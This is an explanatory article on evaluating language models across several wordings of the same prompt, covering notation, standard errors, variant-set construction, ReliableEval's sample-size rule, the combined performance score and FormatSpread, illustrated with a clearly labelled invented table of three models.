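# Reporting language-model performance across prompt variants: averages, lower quantiles, worst cases, rank stability and paired losses

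## Why test a language model with more than one wording of the same prompt?

A benchmark is a fixed collection of test questions with a rule for marking the answers. Companies and researchers run language models on benchmarks to compare them and follow progress, and usually report the result as a single number, such as 84% correct. Each question reaches the model with added text that explains the task, and this text can be worded in many ways. If the score changes with the wording, the 84% describes how the model performs with one particular wording. In multi-prompt evaluation, researchers run the whole benchmark several times with different wordings and summarise the scores.

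The effect of prompt changes on scores varies widely between models and tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in safety evaluation, cites gaps of up to 76 percentage points for LLaMA-2-13B, a model from 2023, after small changes in layout. The research organisation Epoch AI found much less variation when it ran gpt-oss, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, on a science test with several prompts and temperature settings (which control the randomness of the output). Its *Why benchmarking is hard* reports average scores between 74% and 80%. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that some of the variation may come from the marking rather than the model.

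### Items, templates and scorers

The science test in Epoch AI's case is GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions. Each question, with its four options and correct answer, is an item. An instruction template is the fixed text of a prompt, with a slot where a program inserts each item. *BenchMAX* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, has a short template for maths problems in English. It consists of "Question:", then the slot, then "Step-by-Step Answer:" on a new line. The scorer determines whether an output is correct. For GPQA Diamond, it is typically a small program that searches the output for the chosen letter. Coding benchmarks run the model's code against tests, and some benchmarks with free-text answers use a second language model to mark them.

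Everyone who runs GPQA Diamond uses the same questions, but the prompt template varies. Epoch AI looked at four public code libraries and found a different template in each. EleutherAI's template begins with "What is the correct answer to this question:" and ends by inviting the model to think step by step. The template in OpenAI's simple-evals puts the instructions before the question and specifies the format of the last line. Groq's openbench uses nearly the same text but omits the request for step-by-step thinking. The code that OpenAI published for gpt-oss puts the question first, then asks for one of four letters. The libraries' default temperatures also range from 0.0 to 1.0. Two laboratories can therefore both publish a "GPQA Diamond" score after running noticeably different tests.

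Some of those differences arguably go beyond wording, since a request to reason aloud changes what the model writes. A cleaner example comes from LMENTRY, a benchmark of simple language tasks, one of which is to produce a word without a given letter. Here are two templates for it:

- Write a word that excludes the letter "{letter}".
- Write a word that lacks the letter "{letter}".

Prompt variants are different wordings that ask for the same thing and have the same correct answers. In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues tested one prompt that used the word "excludes" and a variant that used "lacks" instead. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large from 54% to 12%, but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL from 19% to 81%. Which wording works better therefore depends on the model. These models are old and small, and the paper presents the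 pair to illustrate how much a tiny edit can change accuracy, so the figures are a poor guide to the usual effect.

### Notation, and the standard error of one score

Write $Y(m,v,i)$ for the result of model $m$ under prompt variant $v$ on item $i$. It equals 1 if the scorer accepts the output and 0 if it does not. Averaging over the $n$ items of the benchmark gives the variant score, the model's score on the whole test under one variant:

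$$S(m,v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y(m,v,i)$$

Item-level results are worth keeping alongside the scores because a model can get the same $S$ under two variants while answering different items correctly. A technical report from the Wharton business school describes something close to this on GPQA Diamond, where small changes such as added politeness altered individual answers but had very little effect on the overall score. Removing the formatting instructions, however, lowered scores.

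Every variant score also carries some luck, because the benchmark's items are only a sample of the questions that its builders could have written. Suppose that a model would answer a proportion $p$ of all such questions correctly. A single right-or-wrong result then has variance $p(1-p)$, and the average of $n$ independent results has variance $p(1-p)/n$. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and $p$:

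$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In practice, evaluators use the measured accuracy for $p$. At 77% on 200 items, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.77 \times 0.23 / 200} \approx 0.030$, or 3.0 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends two standard errors on either side of the measured accuracy, here from roughly 71% to 83%. An evaluator needs four times as many items to halve the standard error.

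This is the simplest formula of its kind, and it is usually good enough for a single accuracy figure. NIST, the US standards institute, has fitted more elaborate statistical models, called generalized linear mixed models, to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. It reports that these statistical models measure the uncertainty more efficiently and also show how difficult each item is.

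Sampling error affects the two earlier examples differently. On 198 items, scores of 74% and 80% each have a standard error of about 3 points, and Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference between its settings. Repeated runs of the same implementation varied by about as much, so we can't tell from these results whether the prompt affected gpt-oss's performance. For the letter task, Mizrahi and colleagues describe drawing 100 items per template, but the accuracies they report all match fractions of 26, which suggests one item for each letter of the alphabet. With 26 items, the standard error at 54% accuracy is almost 10 points, but the swings of 42 and 62 points are far too large for that to explain.

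The standard error doesn't account for variation in wording, because its formula holds $v$ fixed. With 2,000 items at 77% accuracy, the standard error falls from 3.0 points to 0.9, but the larger test only makes the estimate more precise for the one template tried. It gives no information about how the model does under another template.

### A worked example with three models

The following figures are invented. An evaluator tests three models, A, B and C, on a 200-item benchmark under ten prompt variants, v0 to v9. The reference prompt, v0, is the original wording, and the evaluator compares the other variants with it. The entries are variant scores in percent. Each percentage point is two items, so A's 84% under v0 means 168 correct answers.

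| Model | v0 | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 | v7 | v8 | v9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 82 | 83 | 80 | 85 | 60 | 81 | 79 | 83 | 73 |
| B | 78 | 77 | 78 | 79 | 76 | 77 | 78 | 80 | 75 | 77 |
| C | 80 | 74 | 88 | 70 | 79 | 76 | 72 | 71 | 86 | 74 |

Model A ranks first under v0 and last under v5, so an evaluator who tested only one of them would recommend A or advise against it depending on the wording, even with a sound test of 200 items. Real rankings also change with the prompt. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) found that a suitable choice of prompt could put any of its six embedding models (models that turn text into vectors for uses such as search) in first place.

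### Three readers, three questions

Whether model A's 60% matters depends on who is reading the table. A developer building a tool that judges the tone of news articles, for example, writes one template and puts every article into it. If v5 works badly with model A, the developer drops v5, and the tool's users never see it. This developer wants to know how well each model does with a prompt that suits it. For this purpose, Mizrahi and colleagues propose the highest score across the variants, with a check on fresh items.

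By contrast, a company that runs a general chatbot cannot choose the wording of the prompts, because its users write their own. Some of them will write something like v5. The company therefore needs to know how well the model does on typical wordings and how badly it does on the ones that give it trouble. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, similarly associates mean accuracy with typical performance and worst-case statistics with risk assessment.

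A researcher comparing models wants to know which is better and whether that result would hold under another wording of the prompt. Giving every model the same prompt treats them alike, but the prompt may happen to suit one model and not its rival. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that a poor result under an unsuitable prompt is weak evidence of what the model could do with a better one. It recommends that evaluators always keep the scoring the same across models, and decide whether to keep the prompts the same based on what they want to learn.

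These readers can reasonably choose different models based on the same results. In the LMENTRY tests of Mizrahi and colleagues, models built on LLaMA did about as well as models built on T5 when each used its best template. The LLaMA models fell behind on the average over all templates because many of the templates worked badly for them. That gap should matter to the chatbot company but not to the developer of the news tool.

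### What developers and benchmark authors report

The developer documents that bear on current practice all come from Google, and they describe repeated runs of a test rather than several wordings of it. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026) reports "pass @1" scores unless otherwise stated, meaning the model gets one attempt at each item. To reduce variance, Google averages over multiple trials for smaller benchmarks and over five runs for SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark. The document doesn't mention a second wording. The closest it comes is an average over two settings of MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images, that present the question differently. *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) reports an average over eight runs for problems from the International Chemistry Olympiad, and the model card *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025) describes the same averaging over trials. Averaging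 over repeated runs reduces the effect of chance on the score, but not the effect of the wording, which is the same in every run.

Google's report of May 2026 also by default takes rival models' scores from the figures their developers published, although for many benchmarks it uses public leaderboards or Google's own runs instead. When a developer's own figure appears next to Google's, the reader is comparing $S(A,v)$ with $S(B,v')$, where both the model and the wording differ, unless the two companies happened to use the same template.

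Three documents from one company are not enough to establish what OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta do. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, cover far more developers, but they study which benchmarks companies choose to advertise. They collected 231 benchmarks from the announcements of 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025, and found that 63.2% of the benchmarks were each used by only one developer. They left out model cards, where details of prompting would be more likely to appear. Their result does suggest that most advertised benchmarks can't be used to compare developers, however the prompts are worded, because there is no rival's score to compare.

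Independent evaluators remove one of these problems by running the models themselves. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* commits to consistent prompting for all models and includes prompt templates. Its overview of evaluations has a column for the number of repeats, which ranges from one to five, but no column for wordings. Epoch AI also runs its own evaluations with consistent, documented settings. In the notation above, $v$ is now the same for every model, but each model is still tested with only one $v$.

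Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores with its own runs and found no significant difference for any of the top models it tested, although implementations of the test vary. This is decent evidence against large effects of wording on the strongest models' scores on a short multiple-choice test. It is weaker evidence against small effects, because a test with 198 items will usually miss a gap of three or four points, and neighbours on a leaderboard are often that close. The result also doesn't carry over to agents, which are models that work through a task with tools. An agent's prompt is part of its scaffold, the software that operates the model. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5 by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, though those figures mix the effect of the prompt with that of the tools.

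Practice varies more among benchmarks. Older ones usually used a single template. In 2024 Mizrahi and colleagues found one per task in MMLU, BIG-bench and HELM, three of the best-known benchmarks of the time, while LMENTRY averaged over three. They also noted that the reports on LLaMA, PaLM, GPT-4 and Gemini did not disclose their templates. Of the newer benchmarks, *BenchMAX* prints one template per language for its maths task. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, scores several prompts per task and reports the maximum, the average and a combination of the two. *PentestEval* (2025), which tests models on the stages of a simulated break-in to a computer system, adds one paraphrase of each template for three models. The scores moved by 0.032 on average over 24 comparisons, and the paper concludes that its main findings do not depend on the wording. A single paraphrase is a weak test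 of that conclusion. In the invented table, the wording would also have seemed to make little difference to model A if its evaluator had tried only v0 and v1.

Research papers about prompts report more detail. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), for example, gives the worst, average and best scores over its templates, and in one row of its results these are 0.28, 0.45 and 0.56.

Official guidance is still being developed. NIST wrote that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its announcement of a draft that was open for comment until March 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to record their prompt templates and report standard errors or confidence intervals. *EvalSafetyGap* sets a higher minimum for published studies: the exact template, the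 decoding settings (such as temperature), the policy on item order, the number of prompt variants, and the rule for combining their scores.

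## Which wordings belong in the set, and how many are needed?

An average over ten prompt variants measures performance on the kind of wording they were drawn from. If an evaluator wrote all ten by paraphrasing an instruction, the average doesn't show how well the model handles typing errors. The evaluator therefore has to choose a population of wordings before deciding how many to sample.

### Four populations of wordings

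The simplest population consists of paraphrased instructions. The evaluator rewords the instruction template and leaves the items unchanged. In LMENTRY, for example, one paraphrase uses "excludes" where another uses "lacks".

Layout changes keep the words but alter the punctuation, separators, capitalization or answer-option labels. Mizrahi and colleagues found some of these by accident among their paraphrases. On LMENTRY's letter task, the model Nous-Hermes went from 4% to 65% when a colon replaced the full stop at the end of the template. This is another example chosen for the size of its effect.

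An evaluator can also reword the items themselves. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) describes 677 pairs of problems built from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In 341 pairs the characters have new names, and in the other 336 the numbers have a new format, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". The instruction around the problem stays the same. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise uses several generated variations of each of 11,469 questions from two question-answering datasets.

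Typing errors need separate treatment because the prompt is defective and the model has to infer what the writer meant. HELM's robustness score, for example, covers small errors such as misspelt words.

An evaluator can test all four, but a single average over them depends on how many variants of each type the evaluator happened to write. Take models A and B from the invented table, and suppose that v5 and v9 are layout changes and the other eight variants are paraphrases. Model A averages 82.1% on the paraphrases and 66.5% on the layout changes, while model B averages 77.6% and 77.0%. Over all ten variants, A leads by 79.0% to 77.5%. If half of the variants had been layout changes, B would have led by 77.3% to 74.3%. Reporting a separate average for each type avoids this problem and also shows that A's weakness is layout.

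### What counts as the same prompt

A variant is semantically equivalent to the original if it sets the same task, imposes the same constraints, asks for the same answer format and has the same correct answer. Small edits can break these conditions. Mizrahi and colleagues list two templates that both give a letter to avoid, but one says "Create a word" and the other says "Create a term". GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell from 81% with the first to 42% with the second. A term can be several words long, so a strict checker could reasonably reject the second template, and the drop would then be weak evidence of sensitivity to wording.

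*SEAM* (Lior, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for multi-document tasks, uses a looser test. A choice qualifies if nobody has a clear method for making it and it doesn't seem to make the task easier or harder for a human annotator. This test works well for separators and synonyms, but less well for an added "think step by step", which affects a model's output while hardly affecting a person's task. An evaluator who cares about that instruction can run the whole variant set with and without it and report the two results separately.

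Changing the answer format carries a different risk, because the scorer may miss a correct answer in an unfamiliar place. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports tests of 15 small open-weight models under five variants, one of which changes the format. The paper's measure of spread excludes that variant because its effect on the science test ARC-Challenge came from an interaction with the scoring pipeline. The measure includes a variant that adds three worked examples to the prompt. That choice is harder to defend if the aim is to measure sensitivity to wording, since examples give the model extra information about the task and the expected answer.

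A cleaner approach is to fix the number of examples and vary which ones appear. Every SEAM prompt has three examples, drawn from a pool of five and put in random order. Mizrahi and colleagues did not study the effect of examples, but they added an example of the answer format to every template for BIG-bench Hard, a selection of difficult tasks from BIG-bench, so that models got the same help with every variant.

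### Generating the variants and checking them

Most large variant sets come from a language model, because writing hundreds of paraphrases by hand takes too long. Mizrahi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo the original template for each task and used three methods:

- Rephrasing, where the model rewrites the template directly.
- Chain of thought, where a single prompt asks the model first to describe the task and then to write templates for it.
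- Gradual generation, which splits the work into three calls. The model describes the task, then produces examples of inputs and outputs, then turns the description and examples into a template.

One annotator from the group then read every template and removed those that were incoherent or irrelevant to the task. This left the following numbers of valid templates:

| Method | LMENTRY | BIG-bench Hard |
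|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 408 of 461 (88.5%) | 627 of 734 (85.4%) |
| Chain of thought | 1,234 of 1,286 (96.0%) | 630 of 775 (81.3%) |
| Gradual generation | 514 of 652 (78.8%) | 937 of 1,091 (85.9%) |
| All | 2,186 of 2,429 (90.0%) | 2,209 of 2,615 (84.5%) |

The last row slightly exceeds the sum of the others, apparently because it includes the original templates. No method was reliably best. Chain of thought produced the fewest invalid templates on LMENTRY but the largest share of invalid templates on BIG-bench Hard.

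A second annotator checked 375 of the templates, 15 from each task. The two agreed on 95% of the LMENTRY templates and 92% of those for BIG-bench Hard. Some of this agreement is due to chance, because two people who each accept about nine templates in ten will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.77 for LMENTRY but only 0.49 for BIG-bench Hard, where the annotators accepted most templates but often disagreed about which to reject. The published percentages imply that at least one annotator rejected about 30 of the 225 BIG-bench Hard templates, and that both rejected only about 11 of them.

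Mizrahi and colleagues then compared the model rankings before and after removing the invalid templates. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. Averaged over tasks, tau was between 0.948 and 0.991 for rankings by the best score, the average score and a combination of the two. They left out one LMENTRY task where agreement was worse, which they think was mostly due to an error in the benchmark's scoring script. They conclude that manual checking may be unnecessary.

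That conclusion is reasonable for the summaries they tested, which did not include the worst variant. When a task has 200 templates, a single bad one makes up only half a percent of the average. An invalid template also tends to lower every model's score without changing the models' order. The worst-variant score, however, can depend entirely on one template. If 10% of generated templates are invalid, a random set of ten has a 65% chance of containing at least one. At the BIG-bench Hard rate, the chance is about 82%. A template that garbles the task may then give every model its lowest score, which would reflect the quality of the paraphrasing. Low quantiles have the same weakness, since a 5% quantile can fall among the invalid templates.

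For a worst-case score, one person should check every variant against the four conditions, and a second person should check at least a sample. They should finish before anyone runs the models being compared, so that a low score can't influence which variants they reject as invalid.

### Resampling several settings at once

A prompt has many arbitrary features, and testing every combination is impractical. Twenty paraphrases, 24 orders for four answer options, three styles of option label and three separators already make 4,320 prompts. Evaluators can instead draw combinations at random.

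SEAM does this for six datasets covering summarisation, question answering and coreference (finding expressions in different documents that refer to the same thing). Each run draws five settings: one of 20 paraphrases of the instruction, the order of the documents, the examples, the order of the examples, and up to 100 test items. There are ten runs, and all models get the same draw in each. Lior and colleagues take the reasoning from the philosopher Edouard Machery's work on replication. If an experimenter presumes that a variable doesn't affect the outcome, repeated experiments should resample it at random to check whether the result holds.

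On MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that need facts from several documents, Llama 3-70B averaged 57.3 with a standard deviation of 1.3 over the ten runs. Mistral-7B averaged 11.5 with a standard deviation of 4.8. A leaderboard with one run per model would hide that difference in variation. The standard deviations reflect the total variation between runs, but they don't show how much came from wording, because the items also changed from run to run and the models ran at a temperature of 0.8, which adds randomness.

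### How many variants an average needs

Ten runs was a choice that SEAM took from earlier work. Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, offer a way to calculate the number. Let $\mu$ be a model's average score over the whole population of equivalent prompts, and $\bar{S}_n$ its average over $n$ prompts drawn at random. They call the evaluation reliable if a large error is unlikely:

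$$P\left(|\bar{S}_n - \mu| > \epsilon\right) < \delta$$

They suggest $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.1$, so that the average is within one percentage point of $\mu$ at least 90% of the time. The same condition applies to the variance of the scores. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose $\epsilon$ and $\delta$.
2. Define the population by listing the features that may vary. For the multiple-choice tests MMLU and GPQA Diamond, these were the wording of the instruction, the order of the options, their labels and the separators between them.
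3. Run one reference model on a large number $N$ of random prompts (they used 100) and treat its average as the truth. For each smaller number $n$, take subsets of $n$ prompts and record how far their averages fall from the full one. The required number is the smallest $n$ for which the 95th percentile of these errors is no greater than $\epsilon$.
4. Draw that many prompts, run every model on all of them, and report the distribution.

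A rough formula shows what drives the answer. If variant scores have standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $n$ independent draws has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, and 95% of averages fall within 1.96 of these. Setting that distance equal to $\epsilon$ gives

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{\epsilon}\right)^2$$

For a margin of error of one point, a model whose scores have a standard deviation of 1 point needs about 4 variants, and one with a standard deviation of 3 points needs about 35. With a margin of two points, the second model needs only about 9. Lior and colleagues note that evaluators on a budget can run fewer prompts if they accept a wider margin or less confidence.

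The choice of reference model matters because the required number of prompts grows with the variance. In the results for GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok-3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, the variance differed more than tenfold between models on the same benchmark. A low-variance reference model would therefore suggest far too few prompts for a high-variance one. Lior and colleagues found that the small Llama-3.1-8B needed at least as many prompts as Llama-3.3-70B. If this held generally, small models would be inexpensive references that are unlikely to underestimate the number larger models need, but the evidence is one pair of models from the same family. A less expensive reference model is still attractive, since their reference runs cost $420 on the 70B model and $60 to $100 on each of the other four models listed above.

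The calculation is also less reliable than it looks, for two reasons. First, the subsets come from the same 100 prompts that define the true values, so large subsets overlap heavily with the full set and their errors shrink automatically. For the largest variance on MMLU, 0.0031 (a standard deviation of 5.6 points), the formula gives about 119 prompts, but the subset method would give about 55. Second, a margin of 0.01 is meaningless for the variance, because every variance in the paper's results is below 0.01 and an estimate of zero would pass. In practice, the recipe sets the number of variants for the average. A low quantile needs many more, since only a few variants fall in the tail.

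### Rewording every question in the LALA benchmark

Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026), in *The LALA Benchmark*, applied ReliableEval to 236 open-ended questions about language and literature. They varied the wording of the questions themselves, with up to ten versions of each. The language model Qwen3 14B, instructed to keep the meaning and the expected answer, wrote 2,128 of the 2,131 versions. Fourteen questions had no acceptable rewording, which left 222. Seventeen models answered every version, giving 36,227 responses. For each model, Foster and colleagues averaged the scores within each question and then across questions, so a question with four versions counts as much as one with ten.

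Some faulty versions passed the automatic checks. One question asked for a "Miltonic sonnet", which has a definite structure that the marking scheme assesses. An accepted version asked for a "sonnet inspired by Milton", which allows a looser imitation. Another question presented a passage by Kant with the word "genome" inserted, and a good answer had to point out the anachronism. The accepted version changed the task by adding a question about Kant's concept of a natural purpose, which drew attention away from the inserted word. The model answer stayed the same for both questions.

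Item rewordings are especially prone to this. A person can read ten instruction templates in a few minutes, but LALA had over two thousand separate texts, each of which could contain a different error. Some LALA questions also contain deliberate typing errors as part of the test, and a rewriting model that corrected them would remove that difficulty.

### Crossing variants with items, or drawing at random

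An evaluator can run every variant on every item, which is called a crossed design. With 10 variants and 200 items, this takes 2,000 calls to each model. Drawing one random variant for each item takes only 200 calls. Mizrahi and colleagues used this random design for four OpenAI models that were too expensive to test in full, and repeated it 20 times.

If the goal is an average, drawing items and prompts at random gives a better estimate from the same number of calls. HELM tested each item with three sets of examples. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) compares this with spending the same number of calls on random item-prompt pairs, and finds the random pairs more reliable. Suppose that a model scores 77% on average and its variant scores have a standard deviation of 3 points. With 3,000 calls, an evaluator can test 1,000 items with each of 3 prompts. The choice of prompts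 then contributes an error of $3/\sqrt{3} \approx 1.7$ points and the choice of items up to 1.3 points, which combine to about 2.2 points. With 3,000 different items, each under its own random prompt, the error is about 0.8 points. The gain is smaller when the benchmark has only 200 items, because no design can add more.

However, drawing templates at random loses the scores for individual variants. If each of 200 items is given a random template from a set of 200, each template gets about one item, which is too few to estimate $S(m,v)$. Repeating the draw doesn't solve this, because each repeat mixes many templates. Good and bad wordings largely cancel out, so scores vary much less between repeats than between variants.

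| Design | Calls per model, 200 items | Summaries it permits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 variants, each on every item | 2,000 | Average, spread, worst variant, ranking under each variant, flips (items that change between right and wrong) |
| One random variant per item | 200 | Average |
| One random variant per item, 20 repeats | 4,000 | A more precise average, some flips |
| 10 separate rewordings of each item | 2,000 | Average, flips, worst result on each item |

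The last row describes LALA's design for a question with the full ten versions. It also gives no variant scores, because the third rewording of one question does not correspond to the third rewording of another. An evaluator who wants to identify the worst variant or measure rank stability needs shared templates and a crossed design. In any design, every model should get the same item-prompt pairs so that none gets an easier sample.

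### Weighting variants by how people write

In ReliableEval, Lior and colleagues treat all equivalent prompts as equally likely and mention other distributions as an extension. Equal weighting favours whichever kinds of phrasing the generator produced most often. In the LMENTRY set of Mizrahi and colleagues, for example, 56% of the valid templates came from the chain-of-thought method, so an unweighted average leans towards the phrasings that GPT-3.5-Turbo produced with that method.

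A company with a chatbot has a better option if it can estimate from its logs how often users write in each style. It gives every variant a weight $w_v$, with the weights summing to 1, and calculates

$$\bar{S}_w(m) = \sum_v w_v\, S(m,v)$$

In the example with eight paraphrases and two layout changes, let $q$ be the share of users whose prompts have the unusual layouts. Model A's weighted average is $82.1 - 15.6q$ and model B's is $77.6 - 0.6q$. A is the better choice if fewer than 30% of users write that way, and B if more do. To decide, the company only needs to know whether $q$ is above or below 30%.

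A researcher comparing models for general use has no such logs, so equal weights within each population are a sensible default if the report states them. Weights affect the average and the quantiles but not the worst-variant score, which counts a rare wording as much as a common one.

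## What do the average, the best score and the spread tell a reader?

After running $K$ variants on every item, an evaluator has $K$ variant scores for each model. There are six common ways to reduce them to one number:

- The mean, $\bar{S}(m) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_v S(m,v)$, estimates the score under a wording drawn at random from the chosen population.
- The median is the middle score, or the average of the two middle scores if $K$ is even. The model does at least this well on half of the wordings.
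- The maximum is the score under the best wording tried.
- The sample standard deviation, $s(m) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_v (S(m,v)-\bar{S}(m))^2}$, shows roughly how far a variant score typically lies from the mean.
- The range, the maximum minus the lowest score, shows how much the choice of wording can matter within the set.
- The coefficient of variation, $s(m)/\bar{S}(m)$, expresses the standard deviation as a share of the mean.

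For the three invented models, the results are:

| Summary | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (%) | 79.0 | 77.5 | 77.0 |
| Median (%) | 81.5 | 77.5 | 75.0 |
| Maximum (%) | 85 | 80 | 88 |
| Standard deviation (points) | 7.5 | 1.4 | 6.2 |
| Range (points) | 25 | 5 | 18 |
| Coefficient of variation | 9.5% | 1.8% | 8.0% |

Model A has the highest mean, model C has the highest maximum, and model B's score depends least on the wording. The developer of the news tool can choose one template and keep using it, and would therefore lean towards C, even though C has the lowest mean.

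A's median is 2.5 points above its mean because v5 and v9 pull the mean down. The median would still be 81.5% even if A got every item wrong under v5. That is useful if the evaluator suspects that v5 is a faulty paraphrase, but it is a drawback for the chatbot company.

The standard deviation and the range should always appear next to a mean or median, because they don't show how well a model performs. A model that guesses on four-option questions scores about 25% under every variant, so its spread is close to zero. The coefficient of variation divides the standard deviation by the mean, so it depends on whether the evaluator counts right or wrong answers. If a model averages 98% correct with a standard deviation of 1 point, the coefficient is about 1% for its accuracy and 50% for its error rate. For accuracies, the standard deviation in percentage points is easier to interpret.

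### The best score needs fresh items

The maximum is biased upwards because a variant can come first partly by luck. If a model's true accuracy is 77% under all ten variants, each score on 200 items has a standard error of 3.0 points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the ten would average almost 82%, about 1.5 standard errors too high. The real bias is smaller because the variants share the same items, so an unusually hard set lowers all ten scores together.

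The problem gets worse with more variants and fewer items. Each LMENTRY task had about 240 valid templates, each run on at most 100 items. At 50% accuracy, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 14 points for the bias.

Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to check the chosen template on a new sample. The developer picks the best template on one set of items, runs it on items that played no part in the choice, and reports the second score. To find the best templates for four OpenAI models, Mizrahi and colleagues used a method that takes less compute. They ran every template on 10 items, the best 100 on another 10, and the best 10 of those on the remaining items, then took the winner. This method leaves some bias, because the last step uses the same items to choose the winner and to score it.

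A high quantile depends less on a single lucky variant than the best score does. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) interpret the 95% quantile as the performance an expert prompt engineer could achieve, and the median as typical performance.

### Does the combined score make sense?

Mizrahi and colleagues call the maximum MaxP and the mean AvgP. They also propose a combined performance score (CPS) for anyone who wants a model with both a high peak and stable results. It uses a quantity called saturation, which is 1 when the mean equals the maximum:

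$$Sat = 1 - (MaxP - AvgP), \qquad CPS = Sat \times MaxP$$

*Evalita-LLM* uses the same combination. For model A, saturation is $1 - (0.85 - 0.79) = 0.94$, and the combined score is $0.94 \times 0.85 = 0.799$. Model B gets 0.780 and model C gets 0.783. A model that scores equally badly on every prompt has a saturation of 1, but multiplying by its low maximum keeps its combined score low.

The product has a stranger property, which is easier to see after substituting for saturation:

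$$CPS = MaxP \times (1 + AvgP - MaxP)$$

With the mean held fixed, the combined score rises with the maximum only until MaxP reaches $(1 + AvgP)/2$, and then falls. A model can therefore improve on one template, get no worse on any other, and receive a lower combined score. For example, on LMENTRY's rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B had a maximum of 0.74 and a mean of 0.17, which gives a combined score of 0.32. If its best template had reached 0.90 and nothing else had changed, the combined score would have been about 0.24.

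The formula also weights the mean and the maximum differently for different models. For model A, a small gain in the mean adds about nine times as much to the combined score as an equal gain in the maximum. For a weak model with a mean of 0.20 and a maximum of 0.30, a small gain in the maximum adds twice as much as an equal gain in the mean. Few users are likely to have priorities that shift in this way.

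Mizrahi and colleagues justify the combination by analogy with the F1 score, which is computed from precision (the share of a system's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true positives that it finds). The analogy supports combining two numbers but not this particular formula, because F1 is a harmonic mean and the formula is a product. The harmonic mean of MaxP and AvgP is 0.819 for model A, 0.787 for B and 0.821 for C, so C ranks first instead of A.

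They recommend the score for products such as multi-purpose chatbots. Users of these products don't know the best template, so the maximum has little bearing on their experience. If users reword a request after a bad answer, the evaluator should measure success after two or three attempts rather than use the maximum. Reporting the mean and the maximum separately is simpler and lets readers decide how much each matters.

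### Ranges from different studies are not comparable

The 76-point gap that *EvalSafetyGap* cites for LLaMA-2-13B comes from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They measured sensitivity by the range and used hand-written rules to generate equivalent formats that differed only in layout: separators, spaces, the capitalization of labels such as "Passage" and "Answer", and the numbering of options. With ten random formats for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, the median range was 7.5 points. In one of their more extreme examples, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. They tested LLaMA-2, Falcon and GPT-3.5, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the method is still relevant.

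Sclar and colleagues describe their ranges as lower bounds because they tested only ten formats. Adding a format can widen the range but never narrow it. In the invented table, model A's range is 5 points over v0 to v4 and 25 points with v5 included. If variant scores follow a normal distribution, the expected range is about 1.1 standard deviations for 2 variants, 3.1 for 10, 3.7 for 20 and 5.0 for 100. From tests of 500 formats, Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from 10 to 20 formats would widen the range by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks.

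The same paper reports a median range of 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B with 320 formats. Comparing this with the earlier 7.5 points would exaggerate the larger model's sensitivity, since part of the difference comes from testing 32 times as many formats. GPT-3.5 had a median range of 6.4 points with 320 formats, but Sclar and colleagues scored it differently. They scored LLaMA by checking which valid answer it assigned the highest probability. They had no access to GPT-3.5's full probabilities, so they compared the start of its output with the expected answer.

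Finding the range over hundreds of formats would normally take a great many calls. Their tool, FormatSpread, spends half of its budget looking for the best format and half looking for the worst. For each format, it keeps an estimate of the accuracy and of the uncertainty around it. It then repeats three steps:

1. Draw a random plausible accuracy for every format from these estimates.
2. Test the format with the highest draw (or the lowest, in the search for the worst) on a small batch of new items.
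3. Update that format's estimate.

Most calls therefore go to formats that could still turn out to be the best or worst. With 320 formats and 2,500 items, Sclar and colleagues could estimate the range to within 2 points using 5% of the calls a full test would need. Formats in the middle get few calls, so the results are poorly suited to calculating a standard deviation.

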